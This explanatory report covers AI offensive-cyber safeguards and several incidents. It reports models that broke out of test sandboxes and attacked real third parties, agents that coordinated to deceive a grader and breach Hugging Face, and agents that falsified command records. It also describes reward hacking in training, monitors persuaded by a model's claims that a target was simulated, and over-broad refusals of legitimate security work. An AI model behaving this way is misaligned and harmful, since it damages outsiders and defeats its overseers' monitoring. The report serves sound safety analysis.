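RAND's agents solved the challenges because Claude did not refuse to attempt them. Anthropic has since placed much stricter limits on public use. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". On Opus 5, a monitoring program checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which decides whether to block the conversation.

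Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled binaries. It regards searching binaries as "more commonly an offensive technique" because developers usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers usually lack it for the commercial products they target.

Another argument for the rule is that someone who finds a flaw in another company's binary can usually only report it, protect themselves against it or exploit it, whereas a developer who finds a flaw in their own source code can fix it the same day. The N-day results also support the rule, because Mythos Preview did not struggle without source code, and there would be little reason to block binary searches if it had.

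However, one kind of request can be more likely to be malicious than another and still usually be legitimate. Suppose attackers made one in 1,000 of the requests to search source code and one in 50 of the requests to search binaries. Binary searches would be 20 times as likely to be malicious, yet blocking them all would stop 49 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That could still be worthwhile if the malicious request would do enough damage. Anthropic has not published the real proportions, so outsiders cannot judge this tradeoff.

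The rule also does little to protect open-source software, because attackers can download the source code. It mainly protects closed products from strangers, and it hinders the people who depend on those products. Doria and colleagues note that security analysts often have only the binaries of proprietary applications, old components and software from suppliers. A hospital that wants to check the software in a scanner, for example, may have only the binary to examine, particularly if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

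Malware is a separate case, since an analyst usually wants to know what it does rather than whether it has flaws. In a list of uses written for Fable 5, Anthropic counts malware reverse engineering as benign and does not intend to block it. But its classifiers also block a "safety margin" of harmless requests that do not look clearly safe, and malware analysis can fall into it. Malware analysis can also involve searching a binary for flaws for entirely defensive reasons. When ransomware has encrypted a victim's files, for example, an analyst may look for a mistake in its encryption that would allow the victim to recover them.

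Security researchers complained about blocked work before Opus 5 came out. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude had cut off several people's sessions, and that anything objectionable earlier in a conversation could cause it to reject even a simple follow-up. OpenAI's safeguards cause similar problems, as GPT-6 Astra's refusals on SRE-Bench showed.

A user may still be able to continue after a request is blocked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic's own applications automatically pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. That model has its own safeguards, but in Anthropic's tests they caught considerably fewer harmful requests than Opus 5's did. The fallback limits the damage mainly because Opus 4.8 is bad at writing exploits, as the N-day study showed.

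The newer safeguards have held up fairly well in tests. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to get around them. The company spent about 100 hours on an early version of Opus 5 and completed one of the sample tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Two other companies completed none. Real attackers may have much more time than these testers.

### Access for known defenders

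When a request could come from either an attacker or a defender, a company can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic used the strictest form of this approach in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology and security companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The partners were meant to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became widely available. Anthropic expected some of this work to be "black box testing of binaries", so it evidently considers searching binaries for flaws legitimate when it knows who is doing it.

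Access has widened since then. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the company admitted about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Fable 5 then gave the public the same underlying model as Mythos 5, behind safeguards. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

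| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

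The scheme answers part of the objection about malware, since an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for Defense Access. But some genuine defenders will still lack access. An analyst who discovers an infection outside working hours needs to have applied already, and Anthropic said in an earlier version of the rules that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about countries where a government could compel access.

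OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme works on the same principle. Customers who verify their identity get models that refuse less security work. In April 2026, OpenAI began offering vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it promoted partly for reverse engineering binaries without their source code. Both companies thus offer their models' skill with binaries only to known customers.

Restricted release makes people safer only if defenders use their head start to fix flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. But open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November. When it launched a new programme for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk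 enough.

### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and identity checks run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these safeguards. They can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The developer cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. Critics of restricted access can argue that it inconveniences honest defenders while attackers use open-weight models instead.

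How strong this objection is depends on how good the open models are. Lyptus found that they trailed closed models by about 5.7 months, so at the recent rate of progress they could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. AISI's test of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network suggested a similar gap. In reverse engineering, the open model Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on both binaries that Doria and colleagues used, and no company could block it.

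Tests may also underrate smaller open models. In another part of their study, Doria and colleagues gave each model the whole decompiled program at once instead of having it request functions through a tool. The three closed models showed no significant change as a group. The six open models gained an average of 2.73 points out of seven on one challenge and 1.37 on the other. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 on the first challenge, level with the best humans, but did not improve comparably on the second. Some open models evidently analyze code better than their results with tools show, and anyone can improve the tools.

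However, these binaries were small and unprotected. On SRE-Bench, GLM-5.2 solved no binary completely, while protection barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score. An attacker who needs to get through strong protection therefore still has good reason to want a closed model, and restricting access to those models limits what such an attacker can do.

This reply addresses only part of the danger, because much software has no such protection. An attacker with an open model can choose easier targets, and many crimes don't depend on which unpatched machine is attacked. GLM-5.2 may also not be representative of other open models, such as Kimi K3.

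The closed models' lead on protected binaries is probably temporary as well. If open models trail by six or seven months on this skill too, one of them should reach Astra's current level around the spring of 2027. The lag could be longer, since those estimates come from other kinds of task. Restricting the best models gives defenders roughly the length of that lag to find and fix flaws, but patching is slow, so many flaws will probably still be open when it ends.

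## Incidents outside the test environment

Access rules can keep a capable model away from people who might misuse it, but they don't stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own. In 2026, models taking security tests broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. That same year, attackers began using AI agents on a noticeable scale.

These are separate routes to harm. The attackers meant to break in, but the models in the test incidents left their exercises without being asked, so those incidents are evidence about propensity as well as skill.

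### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August it realised the search had missed some tests, and it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

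All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by one outside partner, which the news site BTW Media names as Irregular. The instructions described a fictional target and included a statement that Claude had no internet access, but they did not specify which systems it was allowed to target. A setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models ran without cyber safeguards, as they usually do in tests of their full ability.

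| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an unrelated machine and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
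| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system and downloaded files |
| Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |

The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the package does not seem to have harmed ordinary users. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which suggests that its mistake was not due to chance.

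### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what it wrote. Besides the open connection, Anthropic now blames two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

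Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence of bias. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output that the original had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access.

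In another experiment, the researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added clues that the internet was real, and let the model continue. In about 88% of cases, up from 11%, it now wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. Only telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

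Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack it. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of cases in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

The remaining two incidents might not have happened if the models had been able to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times. When given a working command for ending a broken task without penalty, the internal model always used it within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Instructions to stay in bounds also help, but their effect can fade quickly. A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it had appeared three turns earlier.

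Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so the diagnosis still relies on Anthropic's own work.

### Newer models in the same situation

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model would behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them, including capture-the-flag tasks that a model could solve only by going out of bounds. It counted the runs in which a model took severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. It also used a separate set of ordinary coding tasks to test whether models would try to escape a sandbox when they could not finish the job inside it.

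| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In these results, more skilled models were not consistently more willing to break the rules. Sonnet 4.6, which exploited none of the Windows flaws in the N-day study, tried to leave its sandbox more often than any other model. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of the group, made no such attempts and was far less harmful than Mythos 5 in the security exercise. A developer can evidently make a model both better at hacking and less likely to break the rules.

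The differences between the percentages matter more than their exact values, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often a model faces an impossible task with unclear limits in real work. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The original incidents show that Mythos 5 can mistake the real internet for a simulation, which makes its behaviour much more worrying than if it were harmful only in simulations.

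Anthropic also looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training attempts, most often when a model argued that the tests would not check something. The rate did not rise during training. It fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training for Mythos 5, and stayed roughly flat for three of the other four models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning.

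The training rate is a poor predictor of the serious cases. Mythos 5's rate was falling, but the model still produced the worst of the four incidents. Anthropic says the link between the mild and severe forms is unclear.

Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from a point midway through the released model's training, using more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, but now considers leaving them out a mistake.

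### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did far more damage in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this model.

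The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave messages for one another there. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

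The attack seems to have started with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

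According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a second grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They set out to deceive this grader, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, and METR says the agents could have simply submitted the flags they already had.

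OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Both motives were probably present among so many agents, and some did download private benchmark files. METR's account has more published support, because METR quotes the agents' reasoning and notes that many were already sure their tasks had no legitimate solution.

METR's staff had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the agents' summaries but could not rule them out, and it warns that the summaries may have described the agents under investigation too favorably.

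### Whether training had rewarded such behaviour

OpenAI reviewed its own training and found cases in which a model had been rewarded for bypassing restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward, much as Composer could earn one by recovering a deleted feature. In another task, an agent's tools could not do what was required, so it gave itself administrator rights and finished the job.

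OpenAI also found that such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The model was trained while agents could already reach the internet and leave one another messages through the same package service. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* presents the rewards as one of the report's main findings.

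The dispute is over how much these rewards contributed. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The rising rate is not conclusive, because a model that gets better at finding openings will find more of them even if it is no more inclined to look. METR could not investigate the effects of training because OpenAI's terms excluded them. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

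The best experimental evidence comes from Anthropic, which built a simplified simulation of the attack. The exploits were deliberately easy, so that the simulation would test willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models tested, including Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs, so the extra training very probably made the difference.

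Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore make it willing to attack outsiders. It is unclear whether OpenAI's training rewarded enough cheating to have this effect, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately encouraged the habit, while OpenAI was trying to remove it. The finding is compatible with the flat rate of biased reasoning in Anthropic's own training runs, since a model can cheat openly without using biased reasoning to justify it.

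In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The same model may therefore be much safer when customers use it through those products than in a laboratory test.

### People who attack with AI agents

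The evidence about human attackers consists mainly of government warnings, which changed markedly within a few months. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes a US advisory from August about attempts on industrial controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. The attackers used known flaws and scripts written with AI. At that stage, they were mostly looking for targets and preparing their tools.

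In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with victims in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

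The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. The tools also didn't give a typical attacker any new ability. Most of the attention was on Artex, a program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Its makers intended it for authorised security testing. Attackers were running such programs on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Developers' safeguards do not cover open models, and a reseller can hide the real customer.

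The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the FBI wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically but still have a person approve payments.

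People still direct "largely automated" attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) explains that the tools automate the work from scouting a network to stealing data, while people choose the targets and supervise. Teaching models to respect the limits of a task would do little to prevent these attacks, because the models are carrying out the task they were given.

ThreatRoundup also illustrates how hard it is to withdraw such a tool. Artex appeared in July, and GitHub no longer carried it after 8 October. A search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 control panels for the program, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

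In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post and the agency's November message can both be right, although the post sounds like a reversal. In November the agency was describing attacks that victims had reported, many of them carried out with cheap models, whereas the December post concerns the progress of the most advanced models. Open models lag behind closed ones, so one would expect the models ordinary attackers use to be some months behind the best.

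### Which skills the attacks needed

Reverse engineering contributed little to the incidents that developers have described, and none of the descriptions mentions measuring a side channel. In Anthropic's cases, the models mostly used passwords and access tokens that they found or guessed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The early Opus 4.6 found a password in a file. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to register an account, which took more persistence than technical insight. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer, and according to Martin's September report, most of the known cases relied on basic means such as exposed login details.

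The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception. The agents did some reverse engineering to work out how the benchmark generated its flags, but they relied partly on a published paper, and the result did not get them into any system. They entered Hugging Face with login details that users had left exposed online, then extended their access through previously unreported flaws. They also used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get out of their sandbox.

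Finding such flaws takes skill. In its description of the intrusion, OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents found them, so the agents may have used decompilation. In a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed Linux flaw (an N-day). They adapted a published exploit, so they didn't need to study the patch.

Persistence can replace a good deal of skill. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack and that most of them failed. Suppose that one attempt in 2,000 opens a useful path. A person who makes 100 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding at least one, while agents that are no more skilled but make 17,600 attempts will find nearly nine on average.

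Skill with binaries may still be dangerous. These cases show only what was sufficient against those targets, because an attacker who finds an easy way in has no reason to try a harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol could already succeed in more than half of its SRE-Bench attempts without a budget limit, yet the break-in it took part in needed little of that ability. If organisations fix their exposed passwords and open connections, attackers will have more reason to use the harder techniques. So far, though, these basic repairs would have prevented or limited more of the known harm than any restriction on decompilation.

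### What incident reports miss

Incident reports cover only the attacks that someone noticed. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine in January, and Anthropic found out in August. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor as well.

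OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet, and in June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that they decided not to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that they were its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI realised this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that it had already done so. If a leading laboratory can overlook an attack by its own agents for more than a week, a small company could easily overlook an attack by agents it doesn't control.

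Agents may also falsify the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. The examples were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

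Reverse engineering is especially likely to go unrecorded, because an attacker can decompile a patch on their own computer and the victim sees only the resulting exploit. The victim's logs don't show whether a person or a model read the binary, or whether the attacker bought the exploit. The scarcity of reverse engineering in reports of human attacks is therefore much weaker evidence that it is rarely used than its scarcity in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, where investigators could read what the models did.

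Developers can see some of this hidden preparation in the requests attackers send to their models. In its study of misuse, Anthropic found that the techniques people requested distinguished the most dangerous users better than the platform they used. It expects the software built around a model to become the better indicator as agents take over whole attacks. But as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

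A rise in reports can also overstate growth in attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks happen each month and defenders recognise 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. If a government alert then helps defenders recognise 30%, reports rise to 300 although the number of attacks hasn't changed. The FBI's notices included technical signs of Artex, so better recognition could explain some of the reported increase. The NCSC and the FBI may well be right that attacks have increased, but the FBI gave no incident count that outsiders could use to check.

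Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how much harm AI had added. If attacks rose from 1,000 to 1,300 a month, 500 of the 1,300 involved AI, and nothing else had changed, then AI added 300 attacks. The other 200 AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway with older tools. The NCSC's remark that the tools give typical attackers no new capability suggests that such replacement is common, although lower costs could still let the same people attack more often. AI could also make attacks more damaging without changing their number.

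Investigators could measure how much reverse engineering contributes to attacks more directly by recording how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch is released. If models that read binaries are speeding up attacks, this delay should shrink most for closed-source software whose flaws have no public exploit. If the delay shrinks by a similar amount for every kind of flaw, general automation is the more likely cause.
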